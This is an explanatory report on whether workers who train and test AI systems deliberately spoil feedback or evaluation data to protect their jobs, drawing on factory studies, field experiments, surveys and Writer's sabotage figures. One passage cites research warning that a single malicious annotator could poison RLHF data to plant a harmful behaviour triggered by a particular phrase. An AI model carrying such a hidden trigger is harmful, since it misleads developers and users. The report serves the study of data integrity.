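# Deliberately poor feedback to AI systems from workers whose jobs they threaten

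## How AI systems depend on feedback from people they may replace

Developers train and test AI systems partly on material that people make for that purpose. A language model first learns grammar, facts and style from a very large body of text. Developers then pay people to show it what good work looks like and to judge its attempts. Feedback data is the ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations these people produce. Developers use separate evaluation data, which consists of questions, answer keys and grades, to measure how well the finished system performs. An annotator is anyone paid to produce either kind of data, including gig workers, contractors and employees. Developers now also want annotators with a profession, such as physicians, lawyers and engineers, who are called domain experts.

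Domain experts often teach AI systems to do the work they earn a living from. A lawyer who trains a model to draft contracts may later get less of that work. She therefore has a possible reason to give poor feedback, and the developer is poorly placed to notice because it hired her for knowledge it lacked. Anyone who buys such data, or relies on a test built from it, needs some idea of how often workers deliberately give poor feedback and how much harm they can do.

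### One contract clause, from the lawyer to the test

In an invented example, a hospital is buying payroll software, and the contract needs a clause that limits what the supplier must pay if something goes wrong. The supplier offers to pay at most one year's fees. A competent lawyer for the hospital would accept a limit but exempt leaks of staff data, since one leak could cost many times a year's fees. A developer wants a model that can draft clauses like this one.

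The lawyer first writes the clause herself. Her text is a demonstration, which the developer trains the model to imitate. Next the model writes two drafts, and the developer asks her which is better. Draft A reads clumsily but contains the exemption for data leaks, which the more readable draft B omits. Her choice of A is a preference comparison. Comparing the drafts takes her a few minutes, whereas writing the demonstration may have taken hours.

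A comparison does not record why A is better, so the developer also asks her for a scoring rubric, a checklist with points attached. She might give four points for the exemption, three for a limit at the right sum, two for consistent use of defined terms and one for plain wording. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote example prompts, an ideal response to each, and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the same investigation, explains that a computer can check by itself whether code runs but has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down the criteria.

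During training, a second model can mark each new draft against the rubric, and the first model learns from the total score. A mistake in a rubric can therefore affect many more drafts than a mistake in comparing two of them. If the lawyer leaves the exemption off her checklist, every draft the model writes for that task can earn full marks without it.

When training ends, the developer runs an expert-labelled evaluation, in which the model is given contract problems it was not trained on and other lawyers grade the results. They may also grade clauses written by practising lawyers, as a human baseline. Poor grading at this stage doesn't change the model, but it misleads the people who decide whether to use it. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI systems, lists a legal test of roughly this type. Attorneys built its 1,749 tasks, which span 24 areas of practice,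 and models earn marks for finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. The highest score listed is 27.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that lawyers can still teach models a good deal.

### How comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses choices like the lawyer's to change the model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps, which developers repeat in practice. RLHF is appealing because people can usually recognise good work more easily than they can produce or define it.

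First, the developer samples outputs from the model and collects people's judgements of them, such as which of two drafts an annotator prefers.

In step two the developer fits a reward model. This is a separate model that takes in a draft and returns a number, r, as a prediction of how much people would like it. The numbers have no unit, and only the gap between two of them matters. The usual formula turns that gap into the probability p that an annotator prefers draft A to draft B:

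p = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A scores one point more than B, and to 0.88 if A scores two points more.

Suppose the reward model initially favours smooth prose and gives the clumsy draft A a score of 0.5 and the polished draft B a score of 1.5. The formula then gives only a 0.27 chance that the lawyer prefers A. She did prefer A, so the fitting procedure assigns a penalty of −ln(p), here 1.31. Raising A's score and lowering B's reduces the penalty. When the scores reach 2 and 0, p is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model comes to give high scores to whatever the preferred drafts have in common. If the lawyer had entered B despite preferring A, the same procedure would have raised B's score and lowered A's. The effect on the finished model would depend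 partly on how many other answers were also wrong.

In step three the language model writes new drafts, the reward model scores them, and the developer's training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring drafts become more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model discourages strange text that happens to score well. No lawyer has to read these drafts, and the lawyers' judgements, including mistaken ones, affect them only through the reward model.

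Casper and colleagues model an annotator's answer as a function of the person, the outputs she sees, and random noise. The standard set-up also assumes that her desires are consistent with the reward the developer is trying to learn. They acknowledge that this framework departs from reality. It fits a tired lawyer tolerably well, because many of her mistakes are noise and some will cancel out, but it doesn't fit a lawyer who wants the model to fail. Her answers may be perfectly consistent, and they will be treated in training as honest evidence of what good drafting is.

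Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer trains the language model itself to become more likely than its starting version to write the preferred draft and less likely to write the rejected one. The formula is the same except that β × log(P_new(A) / P_start(A)) replaces r_A, and the matching term for draft B replaces r_B. Here P_new(A) is the probability that the model in training would write draft A, P_start(A) is the same probability for the starting version, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its starting version. Basic DPO also learns only from the pairs in the data set, whereas in RLHF the reward model goes on to score new drafts that no annotator has seen. RLHF lets the developer check for the effects of bad comparisons by testing the reward model on trusted examples before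 using it to train the language model. DPO has no such intermediate step, because each comparison, good or bad, acts on the language model directly.

### The people who supply the data

Some workers supply training data through their ordinary work, which their employer records. In a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons while a head-mounted camera films her hands, and the footage is used to train robots to do her job. She earns $90 a month and has worked there for ten years. "Nobody told me anything about it," she told NPR in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Meta collected data on its office employees' computer use for AI training until it suspended the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Mercor offers firms a new source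 of revenue from the records that their daily work generates, with identifying details masked, and the organisation decides what to share.

The others are contractors who take on training work through data companies and know at least roughly what they are making. 凤凰网 reported on one, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT when a recruiter's message led her to Mercor. She installed monitoring software and joined a project for a client nobody would name. She rather liked the work, but the project stopped two days after she started.

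An employee who is filmed at work can hardly spoil the recording without her employer seeing her do her job worse. A contractor who supplies only answers can more easily give bad ones, because often only another expert can tell them from good ones.

Contractors who train AI think about being replaced, but they disagree about how soon it might happen. Khaleda Khan, a journalist who spent six months improving xAI's chatbot Grok, asked herself, "Am I helping make something that will replace me?" She is one of four freelancers interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Another, Darius Osborne, often thinks that he is training his replacement, but working with the models every day has convinced him that they remain far from the quality of human journalism. Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*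 cites similar interviews from the Wall Street Journal. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who contracts for Mercor, said the work had taught her the limits of AI. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off motoring journalist, reasoned that AI would go ahead whether or not he took part. None of these people mentions spoiling data, but few people who had done so would tell a reporter.

Mercor's figures give a sense of this market's size. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes that its network has more than five million experts and that investors value the company at $20 billion, twice the 2025 figure. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day and that its average contracted rate is $90 an hour. In November 2025 it was paying out more than $1.5 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

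The five million people cannot all be working, because $4 million a day would then come to 80 cents each. Mercor told the investigation's reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week, which is a better count of active annotators. At $90 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 310,000 hours a week, or about ten hours per person. That is plausible for side work, although this check is rough and the figures may not date from the same month.

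Hourly rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered up to $400 to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, compared 11 platforms over the four weeks to December 4, 2026, and found that the median advertised rate for legal roles ranged from $20 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $141 on the highest-paying. Part of that range may reflect the countries in which each platform hires. Advertised rates also don't guarantee steady income. Mercor dismissed thousands of annotators in 2025 and then took them back for a similar project at considerably lower pay, according to Tangermann.

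### Four kinds of poor data

By 2023, researchers had listed malicious annotators among the weaknesses of RLHF. Casper and colleagues warned that a single evaluator could poison the data, for instance to plant harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears. They classed the problem as tractable but thought it unclear how feasible such attacks were. They listed separately the mistakes caused by lack of time, attention or care, and noted that payment per item encourages annotators to cut corners. The attacker in their example wants the model to do harm, but a lawyer who fears for her income might just give the developer less than her best effort, which is harder to tell from ordinary bad work.

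The developer's records might show that a lawyer chose draft B of the hospital's clause, the polished one with no exemption for data leaks. The entry would be the same whether her choice was deliberate degradation, careless work or honest disagreement. Deliberate degradation means knowingly supplying feedback or evaluation data that is worse than the worker could give, as she did if she noticed the omission and chose B because she wants the model to draft badly. Careless work comes from haste, low pay, unclear instructions or shortcuts, with no aim of harming the system. She may have had forty pairs to get through at a fixed price per pair, and picked whichever draft read better. Honest disagreement is a sincere judgement that differs from the majority or from the official answer. She may have weighed the omission and decided, after years of such negotiations, that the supplier would never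 sign the exemption and that the hospital was better off with a clause it could get.

A worker who withholds knowledge adds no wrong entries to the data. The lawyer chooses A and writes a sound clause, but withholds the fallback wording she offers when a supplier refuses the exemption. The data then lacks a part of her skill that clients pay for.

A developer that mistakes one cause of poor feedback for another will probably apply the wrong remedy. More time, clearer instructions and higher pay per item should reduce careless work, and supervision may too. Mercor requires time-tracking software on contractors' computers, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs, a shortcut that doesn't indicate ill will. Clearer instructions won't stop a lawyer who understands the task from answering badly on purpose. The developer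 has to change her incentives or take her off the work, then review the feedback she has already supplied.

When the lawyer withholds her fallback wording, the developer has no answer to delete or correct. She may also have every right to keep the wording to herself if her contract never asked for it, so the developer can either ask for it openly and pay for it, or find someone else who will share it. If an answer reflects honest disagreement, the developer should keep it. When experienced lawyers disagree about the exemption, their disagreement is a fact about legal practice, and deleting the minority's answers will train a model to be more confident than the profession. Dismissing the lawyers in the minority would be worse, because those who remain would learn to enter the answer they expect others to give.

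## Experiments and field studies of workers who could be replaced by what they teach

Factory workers hid from their employers how fast they could work long before anyone trained a model on what they did. The best-known case is from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago, where an observer watched fourteen men wire, solder and inspect banks of switches in a separate room from November 1931 to May 1932 (Roethlisberger and Dickson, *Management and the Worker*, 1939). The company paid the men according to their output as a group, so they stood to earn more by working faster. They nevertheless settled on about two finished units as a proper day's work, and mocked or punched colleagues who did more. They said management would otherwise cut the rate or lay someone off. They also smoothed their figures by reporting less than they had made on some days and more on others.

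The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop for eleven months in 1944 and 1945. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), he wrote that his colleagues refused to turn in more than about $1.25 an hour of piecework, even on jobs where they could have earned much more, because they expected management to cut the pay for any job that looked too easy.

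Like the lawyer who trains a drafting model, these men had an employer who could use what it learned about their work to pay them less, but none of them was teaching a machine to do his job. Neither factory study had a comparison group, so we don't know how much more the men would have produced if they had trusted management. Open attacks on technology are older still. Bankins and Formosa, in *Counterproductive work behavior in a world of artificial intelligence*, begin their history with workers who destroyed mechanised textile machines.

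### Soccer-ball makers and a better die

A field experiment in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan where many firms make soccer balls, did have comparison groups. The usual ball has twenty hexagonal panels and twelve pentagonal ones, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons fit together badly, so part of each sheet is wasted. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die they invented that packs the pentagons more tightly. They estimated that it would save roughly 7% of the material in each pentagon and about 1% of a firm's total costs. The saving is modest, but average profit margins in the industry were only about 8%.

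In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly selected firms. Another 18 firms received its value in cash, about $300, and 79 received nothing. A firm counted as an adopter once it had made more than 1,000 balls with the die. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms given the die (14%) had adopted it, as had one of the 79 that received nothing. The researchers found no relationship between adoption and employees' or managers' ability, firm size or ball quality, according to *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

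Atkin and colleagues suspected that the way firms paid their workers was holding back adoption of the new die. Cutters and printers typically earned a piece rate, which gave them no reason to save material. The die slowed them down, at least at first, so using it would reduce their pay while the owner kept the savings on leather. When the researchers asked owners why they had not adopted the die, the most common answer was that their cutters would not work with it. The researchers hypothesized that workers resisted in several ways, including by misinforming owners about how useful the die was. An owner who does not cut panels himself has little to check such a report against, much as a developer has little to check a lawyer's answer against.

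They tested the idea in September 2013 on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. In 15 of them, one cutter and one printer could each earn a lump sum of about a month's pay by showing the owner that they could use the new technology. The other 16 firms got a reminder of its benefits and the offer of another demonstration. Excluding firms that had already adopted the die, each group had 13. In the payment group, eight firms accepted the offer and five (38%) went on to adopt the die, while none in the comparison group did.

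These numbers are small, but chance does not explain them very well. If the offer had made no difference and five firms were going to adopt anyway, the probability that all five would be in the payment group would be about 2%. Atkin and colleagues also found the effect statistically significant, and noted that the payment was small for the firm.

It is less clear how the payment worked. A cutter who had been criticizing the die may have stopped once he could earn money by showing that it worked. But the demonstration also let the owner see the die in use, and the money made up for the time the cutter lost learning to use it. Any of these would raise adoption, but only the first involves a false report. The researchers could measure adoption directly but had to infer the misinformation from what people at the firms told them and from the response to the payment.

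The cutters also had much less to lose than a worker who trains her replacement. A firm with the new die still needed someone to operate it, so the cutters risked only a slower week and perhaps a lower wage for a while. A month's earnings covers that loss, but it might not persuade a lawyer who expects to lose her income from drafting contracts. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, concluded more broadly in a Columbia Business School article that owners who want the truth about a new technology may have to make sure that workers share in its benefits.

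### What workers say they would share

AI makes the problem worse because the system learns from the worker's own knowledge. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) ran a survey experiment to test whether people share less once they know this. Their September 2, 2025 draft covers 1,039 full-time US workers recruited in early 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

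Each participant watched one of two animated videos, about two minutes long and assigned at random. Both videos described AI that can handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides, and both groups learned that AI may be able to do some of their own tasks. Only the treatment group learned that such systems can be trained on recordings of employees at work, and that a firm can keep using a person's expertise after that person leaves. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of learning that one's own work can supply the training data, rather than comparing threatened workers with unthreatened ones.

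The video taught participants something about what kind of input is most useful for training an AI system. On three questions about this afterwards, where the right answer was work by experienced people, the treatment group averaged about 1.6 correct answers and the control group 1.0. Participants then said how willing they would be to share several kinds of information with their employer, and how their work would change if the employer monitored it.

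| Response in the September 2025 draft | Control group | Difference with treatment video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to record a demonstration of skills | 12.2% | +2.5 points | 0.236 |
| Unwilling to document work in detail | 9.7% | +4.3 points | 0.030 |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | +4.7 points | 0.065 |
| Unwilling to share unofficial messages about work | 18.2% | +5.7 points | 0.082 |
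| Unwilling to share personal AI prompts | 17.9% | +6.1 points | 0.062 |
| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | +1.9 points | 0.360 |
| Would do lower-quality work if monitored | 7.5% | +0.2 points | 0.881 |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | +4.7 points | 0.063 |

The p column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the video had no effect. The questions about messages and prompts went only to the roughly 60% of participants who said theirs contained useful information about work.

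Cullen and colleagues averaged the five kinds of unwillingness into a withholding index, which rose by 35% in relative terms. On average, people in the control group refused 12.8% of the things they were in a position to share, and the video added 4.4 percentage points, or about one extra refusal for every 23 requests. The increase in the index is statistically significant, but among the separate items, only the one on documentation passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

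The last three rows of the table make up the draft's index of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The index rose by 19%, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard error, the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than 40%. About two-thirds of the measured increase came from people who said they would keep more of their work off monitored systems, which is closer to withholding than to doing bad work.

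The row on quality is the most relevant to deliberate degradation, and it shows almost no effect. About 7.5% of the control group said that monitoring would lower the quality of their work, and the share was nearly the same among people who had just learned from the video that their work could train an AI system. Allowing for sampling error, the video might have changed that share by about three percentage points in either direction, so a large effect on stated intentions is unlikely. However, the question was about ordinary work, where a manager can spot poor quality more easily than a developer can in a contractor's answers. Some participants may also have concealed plans to do worse work.

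The sample also limits conclusions about domain experts. About 72% of participants managed other people, and only about eleven participants worked in legal occupations. Roughly a third expected AI to be able to do most of their job within five years, while most of the rest thought it would handle only routine parts. People who expect to keep their jobs have little reason to ruin the training data. Expectations may well have shifted since early 2025, and a worker hired specifically to teach a model is reminded of the threat all day.

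In areas such as client relations and project management, more than 80% of respondents reported knowledge that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. By March 2026 the researchers were also stressing that workers believe they have substantial flexibility in what they share, as described in the seminar abstract in *Labor as Capital* (2026) from CIRHR, an industrial relations centre at the University of Toronto. Workers can withhold much of this knowledge without the employer noticing, as with the fallback wording of the hospital's lawyer.

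Cullen and colleagues also asked the treatment group about three possible policies. The most popular would let each worker decide whether an employer could train AI on her data, and at what price. Support for it was about 70% according to the draft's text but 64% in its chart. Letting colleagues decide jointly had 46% support, as did a ban on using work data for AI. Most participants would not have given up any pay to get a policy they liked.

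### What they do when their own data is at stake

Stated intentions are weak evidence, and Cullen and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Their participants earned money by answering surveys, and companies are building AI systems that imitate survey respondents. The researchers could therefore ask participants for something that might really compete with them for survey work.

In the September 2025 draft, the researchers asked participants for permission to use that day's answers to develop such a system. No money was involved. About 95% of the control group agreed, compared with 92% of the treatment group, a difference that was only marginally significant.

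They also asked what payment people would require for a 100-minute follow-up survey, which would help an AI model reflect their background and preferences. The control group wanted $49 on average and the treatment group $13 more, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Some participants, again selected at random, first read that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. This warning lowered the control group's price by about a quarter, to $37, and the treatment group asked for $4 more than that. Workers who resent teaching a machine may still do it for less money if they think someone else will.

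*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a stronger test from a draft dated March 30, 2026. The 971 participants also came from Prolific, and again half saw a video about training AI on records of workers' behaviour, but this time the explanation expressly included their own survey responses. The researchers then offered a $10 bonus for past survey data, which 41% of the treatment group refused, compared with 25% of the control group. With roughly 485 people in each group, the sampling error on that 16-point difference is about six points either way, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The treatment group was also significantly less willing to take part in future surveys at its existing wage.

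This is better evidence than anything in the earlier draft because people who refused gave up money. The 41% figure is still hard to use as a forecast. Only 5% of the 2025 control group refused a free request for that day's answers, while 25% of the 2026 control group turned down $10 for past data. The wording and the data requested were different, and an offer of money may itself suggest that the data is valuable or sensitive. The gap between the two control groups is larger than the effect of either video. A developer that wants to know how many of its own annotators would refuse will have to ask them, using its own terms and price.

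The people who declined the bonus also did so openly. The experiment gave them no opportunity to take the $10 and hand over altered answers. In the bargaining model that accompanies the September 2025 survey, the economists list contaminating data among the ways a worker might protect her knowledge, but they didn't ask about it in the survey.

### Fear of replacement and misconduct at work

Surveys of ordinary employees come closer to finding ill will. Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University Vancouver, led a 2026 study published in *Occupational Health Science*, which Braun (2026) covered for Spokane Public Radio in *WSU professor breaks down study that finds people who feel threatened*. According to the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, Probst's team surveyed workers in 18 industries about the fear that their whole occupation would disappear. Probst explained that a bartender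 whose bar closes can look for another bar, but a medical transcriptionist may find that nobody is hiring transcriptionists any more.

Workers with more of this fear showed more moral disengagement, a habit of justifying conduct they would normally consider wrong. They also reported more counterproductive behaviour, such as arriving late or browsing unrelated websites at work. The team took each industry's exposure to AI from an existing index. Finance and insurance scored highest, and the link was much stronger in highly exposed industries like these than in forestry or construction.

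Probst's explanation is that people who feel wronged see cutting corners as self-protection or compensation. If that's right, a lawyer who thinks an AI company is taking her livelihood may feel entitled to rush through the comparisons she makes for it as an annotator. But nobody in the study was training an AI system, and browsing the web is very different from knowingly choosing the worse contract clause. The contrast between industries is also weaker evidence than it looks. Insurance office workers sit at computers all day and forestry workers mostly do not, so they differ in their opportunities to browse as well as in their exposure to AI.

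Psychologists had found a similar link before generative AI. "Deviance and Exit", a paper in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, studied employees of Chinese companies undergoing reform, according to ASU News' *Job insecurity can be bad for business, ASU research finds* (2016) and Lab Manager's *When job insecurity leads to sabotage*. Workers who were insecure about their jobs were more likely to decide that the people they harmed deserved it for breaking an agreement with them. The effect was stronger among people who believed they had good options elsewhere.

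That last finding seems to conflict with Probst's. One study suggests that misconduct is linked to having other job options, and the other that it is linked to losing them, since someone whose occupation is vanishing has few places to go. Both could be true if confident people misbehave because they are offended and trapped people because they are desperate. Even then, a developer could not use the two results to identify the annotators most likely to misbehave.

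Other researchers have asked workers about AI more directly. In *Assist me or replace me?*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 327 Chinese employees who worked alongside AI and found that those more aware of its implications for their jobs reported more counterproductive behaviour. Emotional exhaustion and employees' sense of what they and their employer owed each other partly accounted for the association. *From Synergy to Strain* surveyed 348 employees of knowledge-intensive companies in China in three waves. People who collaborated more with AI felt less secure in their jobs, and those who felt less secure hid more knowledge. Of the behaviours measured in these surveys, this knowledge hiding is the closest to the withholding in the Cullen experiments.

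### Why the surveys cannot show cause

These surveys did not assign workers to be afraid, so frightened workers may differ from calm ones in many other ways. An invented example shows how misleading those differences can be. A bad manager and a good one each run a team of 100. On the bad manager's team, 60 people fear for their occupation and half the team comes in late. On the good manager's team, 20 people are afraid and a tenth of the team comes in late. Within each team, frightened and calm workers are equally likely to be late. When the teams are combined, 32 of the 80 frightened workers are late (40%), against 28 of the 120 others (23%). A survey would show a clear link between fear and lateness, even though fear did not cause the lateness.

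The causation could also be reversed, since people who neglect their work have good reason to worry about being replaced. When the same person reports both her fears and her misconduct, a bad mood or an unusual willingness to confess can lead her to report more of both. Asking the questions at different times, as in the three-wave survey, reduces the effect of a passing mood but not of a lasting trait or a bad workplace.

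Other rival explanations are specific to AI. Meng, Wu and colleagues, in *Effects of Employee–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Collaboration on Counterproductive Work Behaviors (CWBs)*, propose that employees who work with AI talk less to their colleagues, become lonely and behave worse as a result. If so, employees might misbehave around AI even without fearing for their jobs, and reassuring them about their future would not help much.

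The Pakistan and Cullen experiments randomly assigned who got the payment offer or saw the treatment video. Bad managers, low moods and loneliness at work should therefore be about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference afterwards is probably due to the offer or the video. The surveys suggest that the worry is reasonable, but they do not measure how much less misconduct a developer would see if its annotators felt secure.

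### Withheld knowledge, false reports and false feedback

Of the behaviours that could harm an AI developer, only withholding has been observed in an experiment about AI. In the March 2026 results, people gave up $10 to keep their data from a system that might compete with them, and more of them did so when they understood what it was for. Their statements about withholding documents and messages from an employer are consistent with this, but that behaviour has not been observed.

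Evidence that workers make false reports about a technology comes from a randomized experiment in Pakistan, conducted in a real workplace with real money, though the researchers saw the consequences of the reports more clearly than the reports themselves. The Hawthorne observer watched men falsify figures, but the figures were about their own output. Both cases make it plausible that workers will mislead an employer who depends on them for information.

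None of these studies observed anyone giving false feedback to an AI system to protect a job. To test for this, researchers would need to give annotators comparisons with known correct answers, tell a random half that the model might take over their work, and see whether that half made more mistakes. They would also have to separate deliberate errors from those caused by lost motivation, perhaps by varying the reward for accuracy. Until someone runs such a study, developers can reasonably plan for experts who decline to share what they know or leave things out, but they have no measured rate of deliberately false answers to use in a risk estimate.

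## What surveys and reported cases of AI sabotage show

On April 7, 2026, Writer (2026), a company that sells AI software to large businesses, announced that 29% of employees admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Among Gen Z (born from the late 1990s onwards), the share was 44%. The press has repeated both figures, but they don't measure how often annotators deliberately give poor feedback. The survey did not seek out annotators, and most of the acts it counted as sabotage would not make feedback data worse.

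### Who answered the survey and who paid for it

Writer commissioned the survey, according to TechCentral, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence carried it out between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026. Half of the 2,400 respondents were chief executives and other top managers, though news stories usually describe the whole sample as knowledge workers. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* shows that the 29% refers to the other 1,200, so about 350 people admitted sabotage. In a random sample of that size, the share would be accurate to within three points, but Writer's release omits how Workplace Intelligence found its respondents and the wording of the question they answered.

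All 1,200 employees held non-technical jobs and already used generative AI at work, so the survey missed anyone who had refused it altogether. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), the download page for the full report, shows an even split between six departments: human resources, finance, customer support, legal, marketing and sales. That suggests about 200 employees worked in legal departments. They would be the most interesting group for a developer of contract-drafting models, but Writer's release has no separate figure for them. The release also lists Ireland and the Benelux countries among the places where employees lived, while the download page omits them and adds Australia.

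Writer sells a platform on which companies build AI agents under the control of their IT departments, so it gains when executives worry about unapproved tools. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) warns executives about employees who put company data into public tools, recommends central control over AI, and reports that Writer's customers earn an average return of 333%. The survey's percentages may still be right, but Writer also decided what counted as sabotage.

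### What counted as sabotage

The release's examples are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. ITPro adds skipping AI training and ignoring company guidelines. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) also lists tampering with performance reviews and deliberately doing poor work so that AI looks less effective.

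Pasting a client's contract into a public chatbot may seriously harm the client, but it doesn't give the employer's own AI system false information. An employee who does this is probably just trying to finish sooner. In an Australian survey by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), 86% of employees whose job required AI also used personal AI tools, to work more efficiently or to handle more complex tasks. Some of their employers presumably allowed it. Charles Radclyffe, the founder of a software company, told ITPro that people often turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones aren't very good, and that much of what gets called sabotage is a rational response to the way employers introduce AI.

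Refusing to use an AI tool is closer to withholding feedback than to giving deliberately poor feedback. The employer gets no record of how the worker would have used the tool, but it can see that the record is missing.

It is also unclear how Writer arrived at 29%. Writer reports elsewhere that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. If this is the same act that the release lists as an example of sabotage, the sabotage figure should be at least 35%. Writer may have asked about intent in the sabotage question, or some respondents may have admitted the act but not considered it sabotage. Without the question's wording, an outsider can't tell whether the 29% reported specific acts or agreed that they had sabotaged AI.

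The previous year's edition, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), has more detail. Workplace Intelligence surveyed 800 American employees for it in December 2024, and 31% said they were sabotaging their company's strategy. The table lists the acts they admitted to and how each could affect data that an employer uses to train or test an AI system.

| Act in the 2025 edition | Share of employees | Possible effect on the employer's AI data |
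|---|---|---|
| Entered company information into an unapproved tool | 27% | None |
| Used tools the employer does not permit | 20% | Some work goes unrecorded |
| Knew of an AI security leak and did not report it | 16% | None |
| Refused AI tools or their outputs | In the "1 out of 10" group | Some work goes unrecorded |
| Refused AI training | In the "1 out of 10" group | None |
| Tampered with metrics so that AI seemed to underperform | In the "1 out of 10" group | False evaluation results |
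| Intentionally generated low-quality outputs | In the "1 out of 10" group | Bad demonstrations, if the employer trains on them |

Writer applied the phrase "1 out of 10 workers" to the last four acts together, which could mean that about 10% admitted each act or that about 10% admitted at least one. In the 2025 edition, then, at most about 10% of respondents, or about 80 people, admitted to producing deliberately poor outputs, and the number could be much smaller. Writer's 2026 release and web summaries give no share for this act. *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026) lists it among the things the 29% were doing, which can make it seem common.

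Reporters have also described the act in different ways. TechCentral describes workers as deliberately producing low-quality AI output, whereas Futurism describes them as using low-quality AI output in their work without fixing it. The second description also covers many people who are simply in a hurry. For example, a hospital's lawyer might ask its AI tool for a clause limiting a supplier's liability, notice that the exception for data leaks is missing, and send the draft anyway. She may be trying to make the tool look bad or may just want to finish work. Sending the draft doesn't make the tool worse unless the hospital later trains a model on the documents its lawyers sent out, in which case the faulty clause becomes an example for the model to imitate.

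Tampering with metrics is the act on the list most like submitting bad evaluation data. For example, an employee might record that the AI tool failed at a task when it succeeded, as a dishonest grader would.

### The reasons people gave

When asked why, 30% of the employees who admitted sabotage in 2026 said they did not want AI to take their job. They made up about 9% of all employees surveyed, or some 100 people. According to Angelo, 28% of those who admitted sabotage named security risks, 26% said AI diminished their value or creativity, and another 26% blamed a badly executed strategy.

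Only the 2025 edition allows a rough estimate of the group that would worry a developer most, employees who deliberately generated poor outputs because they feared for their jobs. In that edition, 28% of saboteurs named this fear as a reason. If it was equally common among those who deliberately generated poor outputs, then at most about 3% of employees did so for that reason, or some 22 out of 800. The fear may have been more common in this group, since making AI look bad is an obvious thing to try if you think it will replace you. The share could then be higher, up to about 10%.

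Shares this small are also easy to distort. If 6% of respondents rushed through the survey and ticked each box half the time, they would add about three points to the figure for every act, which hardly matters for a figure of 27% but is nearly a third of a figure of 10%. People who had spoiled their work might also keep quiet, even in an anonymous survey, which would make the figures too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

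The two editions do not show sabotage increasing. The overall share fell from 31% to 29%, a difference well within sampling error, and the second survey covered more countries. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares Gen Z's 44% with 41% a year earlier, but the 2025 edition reports 41% for Millennials and Gen Z together in two places and for Gen Z alone in another, so the two figures may not describe the same age group.

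### TELUS Health and Gartner

TELUS Health, which provides workplace health services, appeared to confirm Writer's result in September 2026. Jamie MacLennan, who runs its Asia-Pacific business, told an audience in Sydney that the company's research was picking up "a significant number of staff" who were actively sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) reports the remark without a percentage, sample size or list of acts. MacLennan's wording is very close to Writer's, so TELUS Health may have asked a similar question or MacLennan may have had Writer's survey in mind. MacLennan, who works with employers, reasonably blamed them for telling staff, especially younger staff, that AI would take their jobs.

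In December 2025, Gartner (2025) reported that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. It argued that executives were wrong to blame worker resistance when AI added little value, and that the problem was often a rushed introduction. By late November 2026, however, it was presenting "AI sabotage" as a new business risk and predicting that employee resistance would keep companies from recovering about half of their AI spending by 2028. Lee (2026), in *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’*, summarised the later report for the Korean news site Insight.

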